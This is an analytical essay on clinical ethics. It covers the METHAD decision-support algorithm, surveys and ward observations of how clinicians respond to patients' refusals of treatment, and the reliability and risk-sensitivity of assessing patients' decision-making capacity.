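*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) described a broader medical adviser called METHAD. It advises whether to go ahead with a medical intervention, in cases ranging from abortion to the withdrawal of life support. The user answers 20 questions about each case, including how likely the treatment is to lengthen the patient's life, how much risk the patient will accept, whether he has capacity, and how well any advance directive fits the situation. The team used three of Beauchamp and Childress's principles and left out justice, because neither philosophers nor health systems agree on how to distribute medical resources fairly.

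METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts joined by weighted connections. Greater capacity, for example, raises the value of the autonomy concept, while a likely loss of quality of life lowers the value of nonmaleficence. At each step, every concept adds up the values that reach it, multiplied by the weights of the connections:

$$A_i(t+1) = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}\,A_j(t)\Big)$$

Here $A_j(t)$ is the value of concept $j$ at step $t$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight of its connection to concept $i$, and $f$ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The steps repeat until the values settle. The final output ranges from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour), and 0.5 or above counts as approval.

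A genetic algorithm found the weights. It started from random sets, kept those whose results came closest to the reference answers, and combined and slightly altered them over many generations.

Meier and colleagues based their reference answers on 69 cases for clinical ethics committees, taken from published casebooks. They generally used the solution a book suggested. If it suggested none, their institute's ethics team predicted the answer a committee would most likely give. They also considered court judgments and surveys of the public, but rejected court judgments because the legal answer isn't always the ethical one, and surveys because they can't convey enough detail about each patient.

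To test the program, the researchers trained it on two thirds of the cases and compared its answers with the reference answers for the rest. They did this with three different splits and trained ten models on each. The models matched 92% of the answers in the training sets and 75% in the test sets. The test results varied a lot by type of case:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Matches in the test sets |
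|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

Each case had only one reference answer, so this table can't show how far ethicists agree with one another, even about refusals, which are at the top. Three mental health cases were probably too few to learn from, whatever ethicists think about them. If nearly all the refusal cases had "do not treat" as their reference answer, a program that always gave that answer would have scored close to 100% on them.

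METHAD's early outputs too strongly favoured treating competent patients against their will, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood. They were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the reference answers. Meier and colleagues attributed this to the many training cases in which a large gain in life expectancy with few side effects had favoured treatment. They corrected it by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was decisive.

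METHAD's network is more flexible than the weighted sums that had failed on MedEthEx's training cases, and with the extra examples it learned to give the intended answer. *METHAD*, the project's website by Meier, Hein and colleagues, shows the case of a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. The output first jumps towards treating because the medical benefit is so large, then falls below the threshold once the network takes the patient's capacity into account.

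The score on refusals is therefore high partly because the team changed the training data when the program got the answer wrong. The change does show that they considered the answer settled. They wrote that most ethicists oppose overriding such a patient even if he will certainly die, and cited Beauchamp and Childress.

Meier and colleagues did not regard committee decisions as objectively correct, so a perfect match would show only that METHAD could imitate a committee. They thought the 20 questions might leave out something important, that a biased selection of cases could bias the advice, and that the program would need hundreds more cases. They also considered METHAD harder to follow than a good discussion among ethicists. They did not intend it to act without supervision in the foreseeable future, and suggested using it to teach students or to give patients and relatives informal guidance.

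### Are refusals settled or disputed?

Meier and colleagues wrote that other clinical dilemmas are often "much more controversial" than an informed refusal by a patient with full capacity, who has a legal right to refuse. Yet the ethicists in GenEth's test disagreed more about refusals than about anything else. These claims can both be true because the two teams asked different questions.

METHAD advises whether to treat. Accepting a patient's refusal and trying again to persuade the patient both mean "do not treat" for now, so METHAD's reference answers don't distinguish between them. GenEth's ethicists had to choose between those two responses. Someone can be certain that a patient has the right to refuse but quite unsure whether it would be wise to keep trying to persuade them.

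Meier and colleagues conflated whether staff should challenge a patient's refusal with whether they may override it. They correctly described MedEthEx as a program that decides whether staff should accept a refusal or challenge it. But they then contrasted this dilemma with more controversial ones because patients have a legal right to refuse, and that right determines only whether staff may override a refusal.

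The two teams also compared refusals with different kinds of problems. Meier and colleagues had in mind the other problems that reach ethics committees, such as abortion and futile treatment. The other cases in GenEth's test involved medication reminders, search and rescue, and driving. Refusals could easily be less disputed than abortion but more disputed than whether a car should stop its driver from hitting a pedestrian.

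The patients may also have differed. The remark by Meier and colleagues covers only patients with full capacity who have made an informed decision. The Andersons' dilemma also includes patients who are competent but not fully autonomous, such as the man who refuses an antibiotic out of an irrational fear. Most of the dissent about refusals may well have concerned patients like him, since an ethicist has to judge both how much the fear matters and whether trying again to change his mind would respect him.

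A direct test would show the same people the same cases of patients refusing treatment and let them choose whether to accept the refusal, persist or override it. If the two questions are separate, respondents should nearly all reject overriding a patient with capacity but disagree about whether to accept the refusal or persist. Neither team ran that test, and neither asked the doctors and nurses who decide whether to go back to the patient's room.

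## What clinicians say and do when a patient refuses

Surveys of doctors and nurses tend to measure only their willingness to treat a patient who has refused. Respondents who would rather go back and talk to the patient have no way to indicate it. Researchers observing hospital wards have often seen staff keep trying after a patient refuses, but mostly with patients who have dementia.

### Four refusals put to Lithuanian doctors

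Čekanauskaitė, Lukošienė and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Patients’ Refusal to Undergo Treatment*, asked 393 doctors in Lithuanian public hospitals whether they would treat four patients without their consent. The doctors answered online between November 2020 and March 2021. The patients were:

- An 85-year-old man with gangrenous appendicitis and several chronic illnesses, who lives alone in extreme poverty. He refuses surgery in writing because his last close relative has died and he no longer sees the point in living.
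- A 52-year-old man with perforated appendicitis. He is restless, won't listen to staff and insists on leaving, claiming that he will have the operation abroad. He too refuses in writing, and staff have no contact with his relatives and no medical history.
- A 35-year-old woman with aggressive breast cancer, who has had detailed information and psychological counselling. She refuses surgery and chemotherapy because she doesn't want any interventions on her body.
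- A 26-year-old Jehovah's Witness who urgently needs an operation to remove his colon, and who refuses blood transfusions.

The doctors who would treat also gave a reason, most often that the patient lacked the competence to decide. The last two columns of the table combine their decisions with their reasons. All figures are percentages of the 393 doctors.

| Patient | Would treat without consent | Because the patient lacks competence | For another reason |
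|---|---|---|---|
| Bereaved man | 64.1% | 34.6% | 29.5% |
| Restless man | 73.0% | 59.0% | 14.0% |
| Woman with cancer | 29.5% | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| Jehovah's Witness | 52.7% | 23.4% | 29.3% |

Lithuanian law forbids doctors to treat competent patients against their will, and a doctor who does so can lose his licence or face prosecution. Čekanauskaitė and colleagues concluded that paternalism persists among doctors despite the law. But the law protects only patients who have capacity, and none of the four vignettes specifies whether the patient has it. The evidence of capacity is strongest for the woman with cancer, who has had information and counselling and shows no sign of being unable to use them. The restless man won't listen, so a doctor can't tell what he has understood. Čekanauskaitė and colleagues thought that distress or depression might have limited both men's ability to decide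 freely. A doctor who chose to operate on one of them may have been willing to override a valid refusal, or may have thought the refusal wasn't valid.

Between 14% and 30% of the doctors would have treated for some reason other than incompetence, such as fear of legal consequences or of a guilty conscience, which gives a rough estimate of how many would override a patient they considered able to decide. The estimate may be too high, because a doctor who gave another reason could also have doubted the patient's competence, or too low, because some doctors may have inferred incompetence from the refusal itself. About 48 of them judged the woman with cancer incompetent, although nothing in her vignette suggests incompetence except her decision.

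Judgements of competence also explain most of the difference between the cases. The share of doctors who would treat because they judged the patient incompetent ranged from 12% to 59%, while the share who would treat for other reasons varied much less.

The Jehovah's Witness case is ambiguous in another way. He refuses blood but not the operation, so a doctor who "would apply treatment" might have meant to transfuse him against his will or to operate without blood, which he would presumably accept. *Strategies to prevent blood loss and reduce transfusion in emergency general surgery* (2024), a consensus paper for surgeons, recommends aiming for the best outcome that the patient's values and condition allow, and describes blanket guidelines as impossible. A surgeon who operated without blood would be following that advice. When patients haven't stated their wishes clearly, the surgeon has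 to judge how well those wishes are known, according to *Ethics in the operating room*, a systematic review.

Whatever the doctors meant by their answers, they disagreed. Two of them picked at random would have given the same answer about the restless man 61% of the time, about the woman with cancer 58%, about the bereaved man 54%, and about the Jehovah's Witness 50%, which is how often two coin tosses match. They were most comfortable deciding about the restless man, the patient they would most often have treated. 64% found that decision easy, whereas about half found it hard to decide about the woman and about the Jehovah's Witness.

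Older doctors were more willing to treat without consent. Half of those aged 43 or younger would have operated on the bereaved man, compared with 79% of those aged 44 or over. For the woman with cancer, the figures were 20% and 39%. Only the case of the Jehovah's Witness showed no clear difference. Age and years of experience were so closely correlated that the researchers had to drop experience from their combined analysis. The survey therefore can't show whether older doctors became more willing to override refusals as they practised or were trained when the profession expected it.

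The respondents were volunteers who followed a link on their hospital's internal network. The confidence intervals, about five percentage points either way, allow for chance but not for the possibility that doctors with strong opinions about refusals were more likely to answer. This self-selection could have shifted the percentages substantially, but it could hardly have created the disagreement. If only 5% of the country's 10,000 public hospital doctors would have operated on the restless man, more than half of those 500 doctors would have had to be among the 393 who answered.

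### Support for the right to refuse, until a life is at risk

In *The Right to Refuse* (2023), Al-Wathinani, Barten and colleagues asked 320 emergency care workers in Riyadh how much they agreed with ten statements about refusals. Most were paramedics, respiratory therapists or nurses, and only 25 were doctors. Unlike the Lithuanian survey, this one asked separately about persuading patients and about treating them despite their refusal.

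| Statement, in short | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients should have the right to refuse | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| They have it even when their life is in danger | 24% | 28% | 48% |
| Staff should not try to persuade them to change their decision | 18% | 19% | 63% |
| Staff should not treat them even in a life-threatening emergency | 13% | 12% | 75% |

These answers are nearly the opposite of what the professional codes would suggest. Most of the workers favoured persuasion, and an even larger majority disagreed that staff should hold back from treating in an emergency. Only a quarter supported a right to refuse in the situations where it matters most, although nearly everyone supported it in general.

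The statements don't mention capacity, though. 72% of the workers also agreed that patients can't use their right to refuse if they don't know enough about their situation or aren't conscious enough to make reasonable decisions. A worker who pictured a dazed patient in an ambulance could support treating him without wanting to override anyone with capacity. The last statement is also awkwardly worded, since workers who support treatment have to disagree that patients "should not be provided" with it.

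In Riyadh, workers in their thirties were less opposed than those in their twenties to the idea that staff should not try to persuade a patient who refuses. In Lithuania, the older doctors were more paternalistic. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the Saudi result is about persuading patients and the Lithuanian one about treating them without consent. A person can become less inclined to argue with patients and still be quite willing to operate on them in a crisis. Also, only 16 of the Saudi respondents were 40 or older, so most people in the older Saudi groups would have counted as young in Lithuania.

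Polish nurses' answers also depended on how the question was worded. In *Between Autonomy and Paternalism*, Domaradzki, Głodowska and Jabkowski (2023) surveyed 202 nurses recruited through Facebook groups. While 75.2% opposed giving a life-saving transfusion to an adult Jehovah's Witness without his knowledge or consent, only 50.5% agreed that adult Jehovah's Witnesses should have the right to refuse blood when their lives are in danger. So at least 24.7% of the nurses opposed the transfusion without endorsing the right. They may have objected to the secrecy, or known that the law forbids such a transfusion and wished it were allowed.

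The nurses agreed more about children. Only 12% thought that parents who are Jehovah's Witnesses should be able to refuse blood for a child, and two thirds wanted a court to be able to authorise the transfusion. Domaradzki and colleagues also reported that nurses with a master's degree were significantly more likely to support an adult's right to refuse (55% against 41%, p < 0.001). But with 139 nurses in one group and 63 in the other, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

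Clinicians in Croatia were more sympathetic to refusals of life support. *The Complex Dynamics of Decision-Making at the End of Life*, a systematic review, summarises a survey by Špoljar and colleagues of 116 doctors and 109 nurses there. About four in five of each group believed that staff should respect a patient's decision about life-sustaining treatment, but 55% of all participants rarely or very rarely knew what the patient wanted. Their willingness to respect a refusal does little for a patient who can no longer speak and whose wishes nobody has written down.

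Clinicians may also find it easier to respect a refusal they would make themselves. In *How do intensive care physicians wish to die?*, 88.5% of 296 doctors said they would decline resuscitation if they had an incurable terminal illness. Nobody asked them how they would respond to a patient's refusal, so the connection is a guess. If correct, it would help explain why staff are less troubled when a patient refuses life support than when a patient refuses appendicitis surgery, which can usually save the patient.

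### Asking again in other words

Survey respondents read a few lines about a patient who can't argue, cry or change his mind. Researchers who observe staff can see what they do when a patient can, but have to ask them whether they think it is right.

For *When people living with dementia say 'no'* (2020), O'Brien, Beeke and colleagues filmed 41 encounters between staff and patients with dementia at a large UK teaching hospital. They used conversation analysis, which examines the exact wording and timing of recorded talk and the gestures that go with it. The encounters averaged about nine minutes and contained more than 600 requests, for instance to stand up, take a sip of a drink or let a doctor listen to the patient's chest. Patients refused something in 28 of the 41 encounters.

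Some patients simply said no. Some closed their mouths to a spoon or pulled a hand away from a needle. Others explained that they couldn't do it, didn't want to or saw no need. One patient with her arm in plaster told the nurse that she hadn't broken it.

O'Brien and colleagues classified the requests by how strongly the speaker claimed a right to make them (entitlement) and how far the speaker allowed for obstacles (contingency). One nurse told a patient that she was just wondering if she could help her relieve some pressure on her bottom. The nurse claimed very little entitlement and allowed for many obstacles, and the patient said no. Refusals often followed tentative requests like this.

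Other staff announced what they were about to do and then checked that the patient didn't mind. They often made the task sound small by offering "a little wipe" or asking the patient to "just try". In these recordings, patients said yes every time an announcement ended with a checking question.

One patient had turned down a shave earlier in the morning. Later, a different nurse walked down the ward with him and told him they were just going to use the bathroom, have a quick shave and get him ready for the day. She asked if that was all right, and he said it was. Nobody forced him, so the nurse was persisting rather than overriding his refusal. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that an announcement gives the patient no chance to decline, and that the question after it strongly invites a yes. The second nurse may have succeeded partly by making it harder for him to refuse again.

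One can defend her because a patient with dementia may not know why he is in hospital or who is talking to him, and a very tentative question may suggest to him that the task doesn't matter. He can learn from a more confident request that a professional considers it important, which he needs to know to decide. However, if a question invites only a yes, his yes is poor evidence that he has changed his mind. This hardly matters for a shave, but if a surgeon announced an operation in the same way to a patient who had refused it that morning, it would be difficult to call the patient's agreement consent.

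The recordings don't prove that the wording caused the answers. O'Brien and colleagues didn't report how often patients refused each type of request, and staff may ask tentatively because they already expect a refusal, in which case the patient's reluctance would explain the wording. The shaving example suggests that wording matters, because the same man gave two different answers, but the nurse and the time of day had also changed, and nobody filmed the first conversation. NIHR, the UK body that funded the study, describes training programmes based on it. The researchers have not yet established whether changing how staff talk improves patients' outcomes.

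All the patients lacked the capacity to consent to the research. Capacity depends on the decision, so some of them may still have been able to decide about a shave or another spoonful of lunch. The refusals of any who could should have counted, but staff persisted. With the other patients, staff were seeking cooperation with care they could lawfully give in the patient's best interests.

### Carrying on after a refusal

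Featherstone, Northcott and Bridges (2019), in *Routines of resistance*, studied staff caring for patients with dementia at five hospitals in England and Wales. Over 155 days of observation, they identified 1,052 episodes in which a patient resisted care, about three for every two hours on the wards. Every patient with dementia they observed resisted at some point, though most encounters caused no trouble. The count includes attempts to get out of bed, so it is much larger than the number of refused treatments.

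Staff always asked permission before washing or dressing a patient, then typically began at once, whether or not the patient agreed. At mealtimes, they usually tried at least once more after a patient had clearly shown that he didn't want to eat. One health care assistant guided a spoon of mashed potato to a woman's mouth, and the woman pushed her hand away. The assistant coaxed her into a tiny mouthful, then offered dessert, and stopped when the woman shoved the spoon away hard. Another assistant was quickly spooning pudding into a woman's mouth when the woman tapped her on the arm to make her stop. The assistant loudly asked why the woman was hitting her, and carried on.

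The first assistant persisted and the second overrode the refusal, but staff on a ward can move from persisting to overriding without ever deciding to. One afternoon, an 86-year-old woman worried about her house keys and getting home kept trying to get out of bed. Staff first distracted her with lunch, then asked where she wanted to go, then told her to rest, and finally told her that they would have to talk to the doctors and that her sons would sort it out. Meanwhile, they tucked a blanket over her legs, put a trolley in front of her chair and packed pillows around her in bed. By the end of the afternoon they were restricting her movement, though each step had looked much like the one before.

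Featherstone and colleagues concluded that such responses set up cycles in which patients resisted more and staff pressed harder. NIHR's *Steps to better understanding resistant behaviours*, a summary of the research, adds that raised voices, repeated instructions and containment often provoke further resistance. The study had no comparison ward, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation staff caused. A very distressed patient will both resist more and prompt more attempts from staff. In some cases, though, the order of events in the fieldnotes supports the conclusion. The woman with the mashed potato first moved a hand away, and pushed forcefully only after two further approaches.

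The same conflicts also recurred from shift to shift, often with different staff. A nurse who thinks she is trying for the second time may be the fifth person to try that day. MedEthEx doesn't count earlier attempts either. If each attempt makes the next more distressing, the decision should take into account how many have been made.

Ward staff often told the researchers that they didn't know their patients. Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals*, interviewed 12 care assistants and 20 relatives who helped people with advanced dementia to wash and dress. In their accounts, knowing the person was central to how they handled refusals. Nobody watched them at work, so the interviews can't show whether familiarity led to fewer refusals or less force. That effect is plausible, since someone who knows that a man dislikes being washed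 in the morning can come back in the afternoon.

### Where rules, answers and conduct diverge

Staff on the wards asked permission, which suggests that they knew the rule on consent, but they often went ahead regardless of the answer. Featherstone and colleagues found that staff interpreted resistance as a feature of dementia and a sign that the patient lacked capacity. Some of the Lithuanian doctors may have reasoned similarly about the woman with cancer. In both settings, staff may have treated the refusal itself as evidence that the patient lacked the capacity to refuse. The GMC's guidance forbids inferring this solely because a decision seems unwise.

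Staff did not always do what they thought was right. Fieldnotes from one short-staffed unit describe a frail woman who had been trying to get out of bed for about four hours. Two health care assistants drew the curtain and tucked her tightly under a blanket while she shouted at them to get off her. Afterwards, one of the assistants shut herself in a side room and cried. A survey might well have recorded this assistant as opposed to restraining patients, even though she had helped restrain one.

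Staff may also persist because of what colleagues expect of them. Codes of ethics tell doctors not to put pressure on patients, but in one case the pressure was on the nurse. She offered a woman a newly prescribed tablet, and the woman dropped it in her tea because it wasn't the blue one. When the nurse explained that a psychiatrist had prescribed it, the woman called it rubbish. The nurse gave up, but while writing her notes she complained to the researcher, "They will say you haven't tried!"

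None of these studies compared clinicians' questionnaire answers with what the same clinicians later did, so the size of any difference is unknown, and clinicians may override refusals more or less often than they say they would. The Lithuanian answers may exaggerate how often doctors operate on unwilling patients. Surgery needs an anaesthetist and a theatre team, any of whom could object, and a doctor who ticked "would apply treatment" might back down when a man shouts that he wants to leave. Feeding or washing someone against their will takes one member of staff a few minutes, so nobody else may have the chance to object.

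Some doctors also accept refusals that the law would probably let them override. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia*, an interview study, describes three patients who refused treatment at severe risk to their health. The doctors responsible judged that all three lacked capacity but respected their refusals. One was an elderly woman with severe dementia who refused surgery for a malignant tumour. She had also refused it earlier, in conversation, and her daughter urged the doctors to respect her wish, so they did not operate. Someone who knew only that the doctors had judged her unable to decide and that the tumour was likely to grow would probably have predicted that they would operate.

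## Whether assessors agree that a patient can decide

Two doctors who both believe that staff must never override a patient with decision-making capacity can still disagree about whether to operate on a man who refuses, because one thinks he has capacity and the other doesn't. This may explain some of the disagreement among the Lithuanian doctors. To find out how often clinicians disagree about capacity, researchers have had several of them assess the same people.

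### How often clinicians reach the same verdict

In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease*, Marson and colleagues (1997) filmed 45 older people, 29 with mild Alzheimer's disease and 16 healthy, during standardised interviews about consent to treatment. Five physicians with experience of assessing dementia patients watched every film without knowing the diagnoses and judged each person competent or incompetent.

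The physicians agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people but only 56% of the time about the patients. For the patients, kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.14, too low to distinguish from zero. Seven of the ten pairs of physicians disagreed significantly. The reported kappa for the healthy group was 1.00, which can't be exact if agreement was 98%, but the difference between the groups is too large for this error to matter.

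All five had watched the same answers, so they must have judged them differently, perhaps because they had different standards of competence in mind. Marson and colleagues followed up with *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency* (2000), which examined how consistently physicians apply specific legal standards.

In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005) gave a panel of clinicians one such standard, the four-part test that later became English law. They studied 55 patients newly admitted to psychiatric wards at the Maudsley Hospital in London. Two researchers interviewed each patient separately, one to seven days apart, and judged whether the patient could decide about their prescribed medication. Three psychiatrists and a psychologist then judged the same patients from transcripts.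 One researcher's transcripts came with a summary of about 200 words on each patient's history and risks.

| Who judged | What they went on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | Separate interviews with the patient | 0.82 |
| The panel and one researcher | The same interview, which the panel read as a transcript | 0.60 |
| The panel and the other researcher | The same, with a summary for the panel | 0.84 |
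| The researchers and ward staff | Interviews for the researchers, a staff member's opinion for the ward | 0.51 |

The two researchers disagreed about only five of the 55 patients, even though a patient's condition can change within a week. The panel's figures are averages over pairs of raters, whose agreement ranged from 0.32 to 0.74 without the summaries and was at least 0.71 with them.

The panel rated the transcripts with summaries in the second round, so practice may explain part of the improvement, as Cairns and colleagues acknowledged. Agreement could also improve without the verdicts becoming more accurate. If five people read that a patient has a long history of psychosis, they may all lean towards incapacity, rightly or wrongly. Cairns and colleagues couldn't check the verdicts' accuracy because there is no gold standard for capacity.

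The difference between 0.14 and 0.82 may partly reflect differences between the patients. People with mild Alzheimer's disease are often close to the borderline of capacity, while a psychiatric ward probably has more clear cases on both sides of it. The Maudsley researchers judged that a little under half of their patients lacked capacity. Better interviewing doesn't explain the difference, since Marson's physicians also watched a standardised interview. Clinicians may agree well about most patients and poorly about the difficult ones, who are also the most likely to need a careful assessment.

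Cairns and colleagues approached 127 patients, and 39 declined to take part. The researchers thought this was unlikely to affect the results, because those who declined had similar clinical backgrounds to those who took part. But a study that relies on volunteers misses people who tend to say no, and they may be the hardest to assess when they refuse treatment.

### What a structured interview leaves to the assessor

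The researchers at the Maudsley used the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), an interview that takes about 20 minutes. The assessor first collects the patient's diagnosis, symptoms and recommended treatment from the notes and the clinical team. She explains these to the patient, along with the benefits and risks of the treatment and of an alternative, which at the Maudsley was no treatment. Her questions then test four abilities. For the man who refuses the antibiotic, they would be roughly these:

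- **Understanding:** can he explain what the infection is and what the drug would do?
- **Appreciation:** does he accept that he himself will probably die without it?
- **Reasoning:** can he compare taking the drug with not taking it, including what each would mean for his everyday life?
- **Expressing a choice:** can he say which he wants?

If he says that he will probably die and that his religion still forbids the drug, he could do well on all four. If he insists that the hospital has mixed up his blood tests, he may do badly on appreciation.

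The assessor scores each ability, but someone still has to judge whether the scores are high enough for the patient to make the decision. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, a systematic review, quotes a description of the tool as helping clinicians to "obtain and organize information". *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, a study of consent to research, applied two sets of pass marks to the same answers from 37 patients. With pass marks based on the scores of healthy people, 31 patients failed on at least one ability. With pass marks based on expert judgement, 23 did. At least eight patients therefore passed or failed depending on which pass marks were used.

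At the Maudsley, the raters met afterwards to discuss the patients they had disagreed about. They found that they had differed mainly in how they interpreted reasoning and appreciation. The more lenient raters were satisfied if a patient reasoned well at some point in the interview and gave some sensible answers that fitted his decision. The stricter raters took anything more than a trivial inconsistency to show incapacity. They split in the same way over patients who accepted that they were ill at one moment and denied it the next. Both sides could see the inconsistencies but disagreed about how many a capable person may have, so more transcripts wouldn't have settled the matter.

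Other problems came from the interview itself. Some patients found it so hard to concentrate while the interviewer gave them information that she may have ended up testing their memory. Cairns and colleagues cited earlier studies in which an information sheet significantly improved some people's capacity. In one case, the raters couldn't tell whether a patient's odd use of language was a symptom or came from speaking English as a second language. An interpreter or an information sheet can change what the assessor finds out, and the sheet may also change what the patient can do.

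The MacCAT-T also treats all four abilities as mainly intellectual and neglects emotion, according to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review. A depressed man might follow every explanation and reason soundly from the conviction that he doesn't deserve to get better. *Depression and decision-making capacity* describes an early study in which 92 hospital patients with major depression took a forerunner of the interview. Only 22 showed an impairment, half of them in appreciation. The scores alone don't show whether depression usually leaves capacity intact or whether the interview misses how it affects people's choices. Kupsch and colleagues, who systematically reviewed instruments published up to March 2024, noted that little is known about how well such instruments work for requests for assisted suicide.

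The assessor's own values can also influence the verdict. In *Assessing medical decision-making capacity*, Ertle (2025) gave clinicians a vignette and found that those who valued autonomy were more likely to judge that a patient had capacity than those who put health and safety first. Two clinicians could therefore endorse the same rule about refusals but disagree about whether a patient has capacity because their values differ.

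### Whether a dangerous choice requires more capacity

Some disagreement about the threshold is deliberate. Like Lord Donaldson in *Re T*, Buchanan and Brock required more capacity for a more dangerous decision. They argued in *Deciding for Others* that this balances the patient's self-determination against his well-being.

Many clinicians already set a higher threshold for capacity when the stakes are high. In interviews for *Difficult Capacity Cases*, several psychiatrists who assess patients in general hospitals said they do this. One described a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing, whom another assessor had judged unable to decide what to eat. After a speech therapist found that certain foods were less likely to choke her than staff had thought, the psychiatrist judged her able to decide. The lower risk may not fully explain the change, since different assessors made the two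 judgements.

Ethicists disagree about whether and how assessments of a patient's capacity to decide should depend on the risk of the decision. In *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, Berens and Kim (2022) reviewed 41 publications on the question. In 22, the authors wanted the threshold for capacity to rise with risk. In 12, they wanted only stronger evidence of capacity when the risk was greater, and in seven they endorsed neither view.

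Critics most often object that a variable threshold treats consent and refusal differently. Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, gives the example of Joe, who needs an operation that could save his life. Agreeing carries little risk, but refusing is dangerous. If the threshold rises with risk, Joe could have the capacity to consent to the operation but not to refuse it. Culver and Gert, in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, argued that this can't be right, because a person needs to understand and appreciate the same information either way. *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker, 2022) also rejects a threshold that varies with risk.

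Another objection, which Berens and Kim quote from the philosopher Mark Wicclair, is that a variable threshold turns the rule against overriding patients who have capacity into a tautology. If doctors could raise the threshold whenever a refusal alarmed them, they could call the patient incompetent, treat him and still say they had kept the rule. Brock replied that the view would be empty only if it offered no other test of incompetence. That is a fair answer as long as the threshold has an upper limit that ordinary people can reach. The man who refuses the antibiotic understands that he will probably die and has a settled reason for his choice, so no degree of danger should disqualify him.

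Buchanan and Brock accepted the difference between consent and refusal as a consequence of their view. Others have tried to make it seem natural. In an example by Wilks that Pugh discusses, a mediocre acrobat is competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Pugh objects that staying safe is part of being good at walking a tightrope, whereas a person can make a fully autonomous decision that leads to his death. Pugh's objection seems right to me, and it is hard to defend a right to refuse life-saving treatment without accepting something like it.

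*The Separate Grounds of Competence*, by Bromwich and Millum, offers a different defence. It distinguishes a person's power to waive claims, as when he consents to an operation, from his claim that others not treat him paternalistically. People usually treat these two rights as one. If the rights depend on different abilities, it would be less strange for Joe to have one and lack the other.

### More capacity, or better evidence of it

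Many critics of a variable threshold still want assessors to be more careful when the stakes are high. In *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment* (2004), the psychiatrist Alec Buchanan suggested that we may want more room for error when the consequences are serious. Pugh describes a similar argument by Douglas. If staff wrongly conclude that Joe has capacity, he loses an operation he needs if he has refused it, but still gets it if he has agreed.

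The argument can be written as a small calculation. Let $p$ be the assessor's confidence that Joe has capacity, $H$ the harm of accepting his refusal if he lacks it, and $A$ the wrong of overriding him if he has it. Accepting has the lower expected cost when:

$$(1-p)H < pA, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{H}{A+H}$$

If wrongly accepting a patient's refusal is as bad as wrongly overriding it, staff should accept the refusal when they are more than 50% confident that the patient can decide. If wrongly accepting it is four times as bad, they need to be more than 80% confident. Two assessors who are both 70% confident could reach opposite decisions because they weigh the mistakes differently.

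Pugh objects that Douglas overlooks $A$, the wrong of operating on a man who has validly refused. This wrong is serious, and it may become more serious as the decision matters more to his life. If $A$ and $H$ grow in proportion, the required confidence stays the same.

Pugh would keep the threshold fixed and require better evidence for riskier decisions. In an example he adapts from the English code of practice, Elliot has agreed to live in a care home, breaks his leg, and tells hospital staff that he doesn't want to return to the home. The nurses think he is depressed and confused. They could ask a specialist in old-age psychiatry to examine him, and ask his daughter what he has said in the past. This may reveal a problem they had missed or show that they were wrong to doubt him. Raising the threshold instead would mean that fewer patients are wrongly judged able to decide, but more are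 wrongly judged unable. Thorough assessments take time and can distress patients, so staff have reason to save them for risky decisions. Joe would then get a short conversation if he agrees and a much longer assessment if he refuses, but he would need the same abilities to make either choice.

Wilks objected that checking a standard less carefully amounts to lowering it, as when a teacher sets an easier exam. Pugh answers that a student who passes an exam that is too easy still hasn't learned the material. His view is the most convincing of these, because it explains why a dangerous refusal deserves more scrutiny without making the danger itself a reason to call the patient incapable. But it gives staff no guidance when a thorough assessment leaves them unsure. At the Maudsley, the raters remained divided about two patients after discussing them, even when they took the seriousness of the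 decision into account. The presumption of capacity would favour the patient's choice here, while Lord Donaldson's remark about doubt in *Re T* would favour preserving life.

Staff who concentrate on refusals may also miss patients who agree to treatment without being able to decide. *Dangerous Liaisons?*, an article on psychiatry and the English court that rules on capacity, reports a long-recognised tendency in some settings to assess capacity only when there is conflict or a refusal. A confused patient who says yes may then get an operation without anyone checking whether he understands it. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice*, advice for family doctors, recommends considering a formal evaluation both when a patient refuses a clearly beneficial treatment and when he readily agrees to a risky one without thinking it through. The raters at the Maudsley suspected that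 they had been readier to find capacity in patients who agreed to treatment. A refusal may therefore both prompt an assessment and make a finding of incapacity more likely.

### Which disagreements better assessment can settle

If a nurse thinks a patient has understood the operation and a doctor thinks he hasn't, they disagree about a fact. They can explain the operation again, bring in an interpreter or come back when the patient is less drowsy, and one of them may change their mind.

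More testing helps less when assessors agree about what a patient can do. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* describes a mildly forgetful patient who could follow an explanation at one appointment but had forgotten it by the next. Two assessors might agree on exactly how long he remembers it and still disagree about whether that is long enough. They need to agree on a threshold, which is partly a moral question, even if both would respect any refusal made with capacity. Assessors can therefore accept the same ethical rule about refusals and still disagree about a particular refusal, and better assessment can reduce only the part of that disagreement that concerns the facts.

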